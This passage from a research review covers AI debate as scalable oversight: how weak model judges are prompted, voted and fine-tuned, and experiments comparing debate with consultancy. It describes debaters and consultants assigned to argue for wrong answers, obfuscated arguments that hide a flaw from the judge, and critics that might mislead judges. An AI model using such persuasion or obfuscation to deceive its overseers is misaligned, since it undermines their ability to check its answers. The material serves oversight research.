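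Results on sound and flawed solutions have to be reported separately in this format, because a judge that never finds fault is right about every sound solution. Macro-F1 treats right and wrong answers separately for the same reason. Marking only the first error avoids arguments over whether a later step is itself wrong or just follows from an earlier mistake. But it also means that a judge gets no credit for noticing that 17 × 4 is not 58 if it overlooked the 350. Somebody also has to read each solution step by step to create the labels, which takes far more work than comparing final answers with a key. This is also a problem when developers train judges to check steps.

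A proof has no final answer to check, because its conclusion is given in advance. The judge has to decide only whether the steps establish that conclusion, so proof grading is the purest test of whether a judge can assess support. The gold label is a grader's mark, often with partial credit. Tan and colleagues name intricate proofs among the texts that people are prone to misjudge, so the graders must be experts, and a benchmark needs to measure how often two of them agree. A judge that gives 5 out of 7 where the expert gave 6 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives full marks to a proof with a fatal gap, but a plain accuracy score would count both as equally wrong.

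## Prompting a judge with instructions, examples and repeated votes

A developer can try to improve a judge without changing its weights. In the prompt, they can specify which evidence to trust, ask the judge to reason before ruling, or include example debates with the correct verdicts. They can also collect several verdicts on the same transcript and take the majority.

### Instructions and rubrics

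A judge's prompt first has to explain the format. Khan and colleagues found it important to state that Debater A argues for answer A and Debater B for answer B, and to explain the labels on quotations. They observed that language models tend to accept whatever they are told unless they are given careful instructions. With their first prompt, the judge ignored whether a quotation was verified. They fixed this by explaining the labels more explicitly and adding advice for the judge's reasoning step.

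Those instructions defined the labels for the judge. General instructions to be sceptical have worked less well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the original judge prompt for the programming problems had four such instructions. The judge had to work through an example before ruling, keep in mind that a model defending its own solution is biased, have a concrete failing input before calling a program wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

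The experimenters then read transcripts in which both debaters agreed that a program was correct and the judge still rejected it. The judge had often made arithmetic mistakes while inventing a counterexample, then used it to overrule both debaters. They deleted all four clauses and had the judges rule on the same transcripts again. With one speaker defending the program, the macro-F1 of the smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rose from 0.69 to 0.77. With a critic in the transcript, it barely changed (0.83 to 0.85). The larger judge's score (Qwen3.5-122B) hardly changed in any format. The smaller judge apparently couldn't check programs as carefully as the clauses required when working alone.

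The prompt also affected debate's measured advantage over consultancy. With the smaller judge, debate won by 14 points of macro-F1 under the original prompt but by 7 under the simpler one, because the judge had become better at consultancy. An experimenter who tunes the prompt for only one format can therefore blame the other format for errors caused by its prompt. Using the larger judge with the original prompt raised the consultancy score to 0.81, a bigger gain than the smaller judge got from the simpler prompt.

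In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how far instructions can change a judge's general attitude. They used 16 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to judge solutions to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge received the question, the correct answer (with worked steps where the dataset supplied them) and another model's solution, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In one experiment, they gave five of the judges personas, such as a strict or lenient examiner.

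When the judges had to answer in at most ten tokens, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across the six personas. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6% under the lenient persona, with instructions to give partial credit and forgive errors. Qwen3-4B did about one to two points better under every persona, strict and lenient alike, so the specific advice can't explain its improvement. These judges could see the correct answer, so a persona's attitude had less room to affect their verdicts than in a debate about a story the judge can't see.

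A rubric is a more specific kind of instruction that lists the criteria for a good response. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with several other additions to a judge's prompt. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can answer directly or write out their reasoning first (thinking mode). They chose the better of two responses from RewardBench and saw each pair in both orders. RewardBench's Reasoning category holds the mathematics and programming pairs, its Safety category includes requests that a model should refuse, and its Chat Hard category contains conversations in which the better response is hard to identify.

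The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter judge in per cent. The last column shows the average computation relative to the plain prompt.

| Addition to the plain prompt | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0× |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4× |
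| Three solved examples | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 3.7× |
| Seven solved examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2× |
| Combining several sampled verdicts | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0× |
| Thinking mode | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8× |

The rubric added 11 points on Safety but only 1.5 on Reasoning. Whether a refusal is right depends on a policy, and the safety rubrics state that policy by defining the parts of a correct refusal and penalising faults such as hedging or refusing a harmless request. A judge can't use a general list of criteria to determine whether a particular line of code works. Giving the judge a stronger model's answer to the same question for comparison added more than 8 points on Reasoning. But a developer who has a reliable reference answer may not need a judge to weigh arguments.

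Rubrics also help only if the judge can apply them. On Safety, the smallest judge tested by Jayarao and colleagues scored 44.0% with the rubric and 47.8% without it, although they describe the advantage of rubrics there as consistent across model sizes.

*RubricEval* (2026) tests how well judges assess whether responses follow instructions. Judges were more reliable when they checked each criterion separately and reasoned about it than when they went through the whole checklist in one pass, probably because a judge checking many criteria at once misses some. Checking them separately requires a call to the model for every criterion. For a debate, a developer could ask separately whether each quotation is verified and whether it supports the answer, but would still need a way to combine the replies into a verdict.

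### Reasoning before the verdict

Thinking mode raised accuracy on Reasoning, the category closest to correctness, from 77.1% to 96.1%, more than any other addition in the table. Averaged over the four categories, it added 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation, while seven solved examples added 4.5 points and used 8.2 times. Thinking also made the judge harder to distract. When Jayarao and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, the judge's consistency was 91.8% with thinking and 86.6% without it.

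Laddha and colleagues found a less uniform benefit from reasoning before giving a verdict. For the 13 judges that could do both, they compared verdicts of at most ten tokens with verdicts after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with the quick verdicts. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, dropped from 91.3% to 79.5% on one set of competition problems when it reasoned first. On general reasoning questions, 8 of the 13 did better with the longer verdicts. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

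The two studies' findings are compatible because their judges had different tasks. Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, so judging a mathematical solution mostly meant comparing two final answers, and further reasoning gave a small model more chances to reject an obvious match. Jayarao and colleagues' judges had to work out which solution was right. A debate judge also has no reference answer and must reconcile several conflicting quotations, so reasoning should usually help it, though neither study tests this on debates.

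Reasoning can also make a bad instruction more harmful. With ten-token verdicts, the accuracy of the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini varied by about 1 point across the personas. When it reasoned at length, its accuracy varied by nearly 12 points, and the strict persona lowered it from 87.6% to 75.7%. Laddha and colleagues attribute this drop to the judge second-guessing correct answers. The smaller judge of computer programs made a similar mistake when prompted to look for counterexamples.

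### Solved debates in the prompt

Khan and colleagues tested few-shot prompting on debate. They took their examples from debates between people, which Michael and colleagues had collected on the same kind of hidden-story question. They kept only three-round debates of fewer than 1,600 tokens and removed the human judge's comments, since a remark such as "I'm leaning towards A" would often give away the answer.

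Khan and colleagues placed each example at the start of the prompt as though the model had already judged it. Each example contained the usual instructions and a transcript, followed by a reply that gave only the letter of the correct answer, A or B, with no reasoning. The new debate came after the last example. They picked the examples at random but balanced the order of the answers so that the examples would not encourage the model to prefer one position.

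Two to four examples improved the stronger judges' accuracy, by 6 percentage points for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as the number of examples grew. Beyond four examples, the judges' accuracy levelled off or fell, depending on the question set. Four transcripts can add more than 6,000 tokens to the prompt, and a weak model may lose track of which debate it is supposed to judge.

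The researchers also tried using only debates that the human judges had got wrong, expecting these harder cases to make better examples. Up to four worked about as well as randomly chosen debates, but using more than four began to reduce GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy, possibly because these debates are unrepresentative. In each one, the side with the wrong answer had convinced a person. A judge that inferred from several such cases that it should distrust the more convincing side would do badly on ordinary debates, where that side is usually right.

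A few examples can show a judge what the transcript looks like, what the quotation labels are and how to reply. They can also convey base rates. An equal mix of A and B answers suggests that neither position is favoured. The mix matters more when the judge accepts or rejects a single answer, because if nine-tenths of the examples are labelled "correct", it may lean towards accepting everything. Examples can also hint at which evidence to weigh, for instance if the side whose verified quotations are more specific is right each time.

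The hint is weak, however, because each long transcript comes with only one letter. Four letters can distinguish at most 16 rules for choosing a side. A shortcut that gives the right verdict in 75% of debates would match all four examples about a third of the time, so a judge could easily mistake it for the real rule. The examples therefore more plausibly help a capable judge use skills it already has than teach it to assess arguments, which would also explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo gained nothing. Khan and colleagues' experiment does not separate these effects. Repeating it with wrong letters in the examples could do so, because any gain that survived would have come from the format.

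Examples also can't supply what the judge needs to check a new claim. A solved debate about one story contains no facts about the next story, and a solved programming problem doesn't show whether the next program works. The results in the table are consistent with this. Seven examples raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 7.5 points on Safety and 9.3 on Chat Hard, but by only 2.1 on Reasoning, where three examples did slightly better than seven. For the two smaller judges, seven examples changed the Reasoning score by less than a point. Examples seem to be better at showing a judge what standard to apply than at helping it find errors.

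That evidence is newer than the debate experiment, which used models from 2023, but it comes from small models choosing between pairs of responses. Jayarao and colleagues' main comparison also gives examples only to judges that answer directly, so it doesn't show whether examples would help a judge that reasons at length, as the strongest current models do. Khan and colleagues' 6 points are therefore poor evidence of how much examples would help such a judge.

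### Several verdicts and a vote

A language model can give different verdicts on the same transcript if its temperature setting allows some randomness in its output. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times at a temperature of 0.8, reasoning before each verdict, and took the majority vote. Three votes raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on 400 questions and reduced errors by 19%, which implies that the error rate fell from about 21% to 17%. More than three votes brought no further gain.

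In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. A loss that small could be chance, but there is a simple reason not to expect a gain. Suppose that on a particular question each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of three is then right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If a judge has a 0.7 chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of three independent votes is right 78% of the time, but if the chance is 0.3, the majority is right only 22% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever way the judge already leans, so it helps overall only if the judge leans the right way on most questions. In the main consultancy experiment, the model judge was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, so voting's gains on some questions would roughly cancel out its losses on others.

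The plateau after three votes has a similar explanation. If a judge gives the same wrong verdict every time, for example because it relies on a misleading quotation, taking more of its votes can't correct the error.

A panel of different models might do better, since their mistakes might differ. Laddha and colleagues took their five most accurate judges and tested all ten possible panels of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge, a gain of 0.06 points for three times as many calls. The worst panel scored 88.82%. They explain the result with a formula for K judges that each have an error rate ε:

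variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ̄]

Here ρ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. The variance measures how much the share of wrong judges varies between questions. That share averages ε whatever the correlation. When the variance is low, the wrong verdicts are spread thinly over many questions and rarely form a majority.

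For three judges that are each wrong 10% of the time, the variance of their average error is 0.03 if their errors are independent, and the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of questions. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.078. At a correlation of 1, the variance is 0.09 and the panel is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single judge. Laddha and colleagues conclude that their top judges share most of their mistakes. A panel chosen for its differing errors might gain more, but to choose it, a developer would need to know which questions each judge gets wrong, which requires already having the answers.

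Some of the judges' shared mistakes may be errors in the gold labels. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, all five judges scored between 79.4% and 79.7%, although each was given the correct answer. Scores this close together and this far below 100% would be odd if the judges were making errors of their own. A program labeled each solution as correct or incorrect, and Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that it may misclassify a small fraction because of formatting. If it misread which option a solution had chosen, every good judge would disagree with it on the same questions, and voting could not remove that disagreement. The small gain from voting may therefore understate what panels can do.

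Letting the judges confer did not help either. In another experiment by Laddha and colleagues, three judges ruled separately, then criticised each other's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the debaters defend assigned answers and a separate judge reads the exchange. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% together, while one copy alone scored 87.8%. The best mixed group scored 84.5%, more than 3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the other judges little to examine, so a confident judge that is wrong can persuade one that was right to change its verdict.

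## When opposing arguments help an untrained judge

Debate adds an opponent who has a motive to point out errors, whereas a better prompt leaves the arguments unchanged. If this works, a judge with no training in the task should rule more accurately after a debate than after hearing one speaker or deciding on its own.

### Why a lie should lose

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false conclusion needs at least one false statement to support it. When the opponent challenges that statement, the liar has to support it with further statements, at least one of which must also be false. The opponent needs to find only one false statement in each round. Suppose a debater claims that 17 × 24 = 418 because 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78. The opponent challenges the 78. The debater replies that 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 38, and the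 opponent challenges the 38. The judge now only has to know that 7 × 4 = 28 to see the error.

This assumes that the honest debater can always find the false statement. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how this assumption can fail, based on their study of debates between people. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. For example, an argument might have a hundred steps, one of them wrong, and the honest debater might know from other evidence that the conclusion is false. If asked to name the wrong step, the honest debater can only guess, with a 1% chance of being right, so the judge will usually see a challenge to a sound step fail. Questioning the dishonest debater won't expose the flaw either, because that debater may not know where it is. The rules also can't let a debater win by insisting that there must be an error somewhere, because a liar could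 raise the same objection to any long argument that is sound.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate in which one debater, the prover, breaks the claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true but doesn't have to find which step is false. The prover must then pick a step whose probability is wrong, and the debate continues on that step. If an argument has a hundred steps and the estimator gives each one 99%, the chance that they all hold is only about 37%, assuming independent errors. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. The honest debater therefore needs only about as much computation as the opponent. The guarantee requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The hundred-step argument fails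 this requirement, because raising each estimate to 99.9% would raise the chance that all the steps hold to about 90%. An honest prover would need an argument that is less sensitive to such changes.

Most experiments with language models test whether opposing arguments help a judge, but not whether a debate can reduce a hard question to one easy check.

### Debates about a hidden story

The first experiments on QuALITY, the reading test behind the hidden-story task, found no benefit from opposing arguments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer, then showed them to judges who had not read the full text. One round of arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did a round of counter-arguments in a second study. Extracts that people picked from the text did help, and quotations alone later helped the model judge in Khan and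 colleagues' experiments.

Michael and colleagues then found that longer debates between people helped human judges, who were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. A judge can only use the evidence that the debaters find, so a null result may be due to weak debaters rather than a weak judge.

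Khan and colleagues strengthened their model debaters by generating 16 versions of each speech and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Their model judge was right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancy. Half the consultants defend the wrong answer, so a judge that always believed the consultant would score 50%, only slightly worse than the model judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy. Letting them question the debaters between rounds did not improve their accuracy.

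The same study gives the most direct evidence on whether lying is harder. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models and ran a tournament in which each argued for both right and wrong answers. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The judge was more accurate when copies of a strong debater argued against each other than when copies of a weak one did. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

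So in this setting, a debater's persuasive skill helps the judge when the debater faces an opponent. However, two features of the experiment favour the truth. A program checked the quotations, which ruled out the simplest lies. Developers had also tuned the debater models partly for honesty, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate might work less well with models inclined to deceive.

### The same material for judge and debaters

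Debate about a hidden story may help only because it shows the judge passages it hasn't read. To test this, Kenton and colleagues added tasks in which nothing was hidden. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read, five had no article and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one had images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

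Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When an article was hidden from the judge, three of the four judges also did better with a debate than by answering the question directly, which is a harder comparison for debate to win. Only Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, gained nothing. But giving a judge the article helped more than any debate about it.

On the questions without an article, the benefit nearly disappeared. Gemma 7B was more accurate without the debate, and so was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. GPT-3.5 improved (p = 0.037), while Gemini 1.0 Pro's change was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. They consider the other two models the best guide to how a weak judge would do with strong debaters. GPT-3.5's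 gain is modest evidence, because a p-value of this size is not surprising among so many comparisons.

Kenton and colleagues also tested what happens when the stronger model argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway. In consultancy, the judges agreed with it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where a second copy of the model argued against it, the judges caught far more of its wrong answers but also rejected some right ones that they would have accepted from a consultant. On questions without an article, the stronger model chose correctly 84% of the time, so these gains and losses roughly cancelled out for the best judge, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. A developer who plans to reward the model for accepted answers might still prefer debate, because it is less likely to reinforce the model's mistakes.

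Changing the judge's prompt did not make debate more effective. Kenton and colleagues included up to six solved cases in the prompt and found no significant improvement, although a few solved cases had helped Khan and colleagues' stronger judges on the hidden-story task. Asking the judges to reason before ruling either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that works through the question on its own disregards the better reasoning in the speeches. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, before models that reason at length became common, so this result may not hold for newer judges.

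### What a critic has to add

The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggest how an opponent can help a judge that already sees everything and doesn't need missing passages supplied. In each one, a strong model wrote a solution and defended it. The same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution but had to explain why. A weaker judge then accepted or rejected the solution. The consultancy baseline used the same setup without the critic. Because the model never had to defend an assigned answer, this baseline is fairer than one in which the consultant must lie half the time.

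The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the correct new grid. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. It also shows how often the judge checked the transcript's claims with its own derivation, counting only cases where its verdict was correct.

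| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

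The simpler judge prompt roughly halves the gain for Qwen3.5-35B, but the gain remains statistically significant. The changes in the last two rows are not significant.

Debate helped when the critic had information about the solution that the judge lacked. In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the solution. In the other two, the critic led Qwen3-4B by only 0.7 points and was slightly worse than gpt-oss-20B. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this didn't predict which pairings would gain, because it was just as true in the two where debate didn't help.

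Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy and rejected right ones about as often. The critic could give the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that breaks the proposed rule.

The last two columns show that the pairings also differed in how the judge responded to a critic. When a critic joined, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking the program and summarised what each side had claimed. Qwen3-4B also checked less. The experimenters conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and the judge treats the critic's claims as things to verify.

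The evidence for the second condition is weaker because, in each of the five pairings, both conditions held or both failed. With a critic no better than the judge, even careful checking might not have helped much. Testing the conditions separately would require pairing a judge that doesn't check with a clearly better critic. The experimenters also describe the rule as a hypothesis that fits five pairings, and they scored the checking on only a sample of the programming transcripts.

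In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict directly and scored about the same. The judge is still needed if the critic might mislead it, but this experiment did not reward the critic for doing so. It shows that weak judges can use good criticism, but it did not test how well they would resist bad criticism from a model rewarded for winning.

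A single critique gave nearly all the gain from debate. When the judge read only the solution and the critic's opening, its verdicts matched those from the full debate in 94–99% of cases, and its score was statistically indistinguishable. A second independent consultant also gave the judge more text to read, but did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems. Kenton and colleagues similarly found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

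This fits poorly with the theory, in which the back-and-forth helps by narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle it. Here, the critic seems to help by noticing an error that the judge missed. Longer exchanges might matter more for harder problems, or for debaters trained to use them.

### Conflicting results from 2026

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of statements about ten scientific and technological topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate, and chose again. The experimenters recruited 507 people across all their human experiments and balanced each group so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

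In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 of 92 people, a net change of 15. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group also started ten points lower. If some participants were guessing, part of the rise could come from better luck on the second guess, though luck alone would tend to bring accuracy back only to 50%. Other participants, who judged a related statement that the debate had not covered, were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance.

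The model judges started with much higher accuracy when the experimenters gave them no beliefs to adopt. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. People improved more than most models but ended far less accurate than the large models.

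In further experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, which brought their starting accuracy to around 50%. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 10 percentage points and GPT-4o by 7, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold false beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been following the instruction to hold it rather than failing to understand the arguments.

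An earlier study with a similar design, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), found instead that debate outperformed consultancy. It also sorted human and model judges by their prior beliefs. Models with personas judged better than either people or models without personas. Carro and colleagues suggest that their own method of inducing beliefs may have overridden more of what the models knew.

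They also tested groups of judges. When people's votes were weighted by confidence, the result was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussion helped panels of models only when the panels were varied. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models and personas, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Truth had no reliable advantage among identical judges, which is a reason to doubt that lying is always harder than telling the truth.

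A side study in *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project that generates new mathematics problems, found a much larger gain. It compared two ways of judging 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. One was a single call to GPT-5.2. The other was a debate among five copies of it, each with a different job, such as checking the algebra or solving the problem independently. The copies exchanged objections for up to five rounds, and the system accepted an answer if at least three of them found positive support for it.

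Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, rose from 55.1% with a single call to 92.5% with debate. The debate system wrongly accepted 3 answers per run on average, compared with about 25 for the single call, and it also rejected fewer right answers. But the single call was a poor baseline. It was right about 73% of the time, and rejecting every answer would have scored 70%, because 137 of the 195 answers were wrong. The debate also used up to 25 calls for each answer, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare it with a vote among 25 independent attempts. It is therefore unclear whether the improvement came from exchanging arguments or from checking more. The debaters also made the decision themselves, so the experiment did not involve a weaker judge.

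In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that opposition itself is a handicap when the judge is weak. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its answer. In the disagreement resolution condition, the two models tried to find the point that caused their disagreement, and either could switch to the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the verdict.

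Judges were 62.1% accurate with disagreement resolution, 57.0% when they read independent arguments from both models, and 49.2% with debate. One of the two answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would score 50%. Debate therefore didn't help these judges choose. They scored higher than the 19.6% they got on their own because the options had been narrowed to two.

The judge did very little in the collaborative version, however. The two strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, then adopted their answer almost every time. Leaving out the rare exceptions, Jiang and colleagues' analysis comes down to

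judge accuracy ≈ P(both models end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right answer when a disagreement remains. If that happens in 4% of cases, raising q from 0.5 to 1 adds only 2 points. The method mainly tests whether strong models can correct each other. Always following the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6% on average, more than disagreement resolution did, though a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to follow.

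Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strengths, using one pair of strong models. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by about 3 for the stronger ones. They suggest that a stronger judge can learn from opposing arguments, while a weak one does better to accept an answer both models agree on. A weak judge that does this will accept a wrong answer whenever both models agree on it.

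### What could explain the split

These experiments gave the judge different tasks and compared debate with different alternatives, so their results conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers.

| Study | Who gave the verdict | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | A weaker model | Accept or reject a visible solution | Consultancy | Clear gains in three of five pairings |
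| Carro and colleagues, people | Non-experts | Choose between two factual statements | Their own answers before the debate | 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, models | Eight models, separately | The same | Their own answers before the debate | One significant gain without induced beliefs |
| Cheng and colleagues | The five debaters, by vote | Accept or reject a mathematical answer | One call to the same model | Precision from 55.1% to 92.5% |
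| Jiang and colleagues | A much weaker model | Answer an expert-level question | Debate | 49.2% to 62.1% with collaboration |

The results differ partly because of what the judge already knew. On the hidden-story task, the model judge starts at chance, and each genuine quotation gives it new information. The large models in Carro and colleagues' study had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues propose that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it must overturn a belief. The human results fit this if many participants knew little about the topics. Participants who were less confident beforehand improved slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

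How easily the judge can check a claim probably matters as well. A program can confirm a quotation, and a judge can work through a counterexample to a piece of code. But in a debate about the history of aviation, a judge without sources can only compare each claim with what it remembers. If it remembers correctly but with low confidence, two fluent speeches of similar quality may lead it to abandon a correct answer. This may explain Gemma-3-4B's fall to about 50%, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

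Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not so weak that it can't follow them. A model's general reputation is a poor measure of this gap. Claude Opus 4.5 is only one version older than Opus 4.6, but it solved 28.8% of the puzzles alone, compared with 60.5% for Opus 4.6. It also gained more from debate than any other judge in the five pairings. Qwen3-4B was also weaker than its debater, but it gained nothing. A developer can measure the gap better by taking a sample of the actual task with known answers and checking whether the critic classifies solutions more accurately than the judge does alone.

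The judges' training may also have limited how much debate helped. Developers tune chat models largely on questions that call for a direct answer, and choose between tuning methods using tests in the same format. Kenton and colleagues suspect that reading a debate critically is unfamiliar to such models, and that fine-tuning them on debates might produce the gains that prompting did not.

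## Fine-tuning a judge on debate transcripts

Two research teams had already fine-tuned judges on debates when Kenton and colleagues suggested that such training might help, and two more published results within about three months. Fine-tuning can use hundreds of solved debates, while a prompt has room for only a handful. The trained judges improved modestly, and several features of the transcripts can make the improvement look larger or smaller than it is.

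### One letter per debate

The training prompt is the same one the judge will see in use. It contains the instructions, the question, the two answers and the transcript. The target is a single letter, A or B. The model reads the prompt and gives each letter a probability, and its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the target letter. If the model is choosing only between the two letters, the size of the correction is proportional to 1 − p. A debate in which the judge already gives the right letter 98% therefore changes it very little, and one in which it gives the right letter 10% changes it a lot. The words of the transcript don't count towards the loss, so the model practises choosing an answer and doesn't practise writing speeches or retelling the story.

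Like the Brier score, this loss penalizes overconfidence. A judge that is right in three out of four debates has an average loss of 0.99 if it always assigns 98% probability to the letter it chooses, and 0.56 if it assigns 75%. Training can therefore improve a judge's calibration even when it can't make the judge more accurate.

As with examples in a prompt, each long transcript yields only one letter to learn from. But in 569 training debates, a shortcut that gives the right verdict 75% of the time would fail about 142 times, and each failure pushes the weights away from it. A large model can also reduce its loss by memorising which answer goes with which question. To detect this, two of the experiments also trained a blind judge on the same questions and letters, without the speeches.

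Developers can train a judge on gold labels, human verdicts, or human reasoning. Suppose answer A is right, but the person who judged the debate chose B with 70% confidence and wrote a few sentences explaining why. The gold label is A, and the human verdict is B, perhaps with the 70% included. Training on human reasoning has the model reproduce the explanation as well. A judge trained on gold labels learns to estimate which answer is true, while one trained on human verdicts learns to predict what a person would decide, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

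### Gold letters and human reasoning

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 samples from debates that Michael and colleagues had collected, in which people argued about hidden stories. They compared two training targets, the letter of the correct answer and the human judge's reasoning. The judge became more accurate when trained on the letters, matching a Claude 2.1 judge that had no training or examples for the task, but less accurate when trained on the reasoning. Few-shot examples from the same debates had also made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse.

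Khan and colleagues believe that deliberation is difficult for language models, and that learning to imitate a person's reasoning keeps a model from learning to deliberate efficiently. If so, a model should learn more from its own reasoning, when that reasoning led to the right answer, than from a person's. The comparison between gold letters and human reasoning can't test this prediction, and the drop has at least three simpler explanations.

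Training a model on human judges' explanations as well as their answers can give the answers too little weight. If an explanation runs to 80 tokens and the answer letter takes one more, a loss averaged over the whole target gives the letter about 1% of the weight, so most of the training teaches the model to write like the judges. Some of the explanations may also be bad examples. Michael and colleagues' judges were wrong in 16% of debates, and unless somebody removes those cases, the model learns to reproduce reasoning that leads to the wrong answer.

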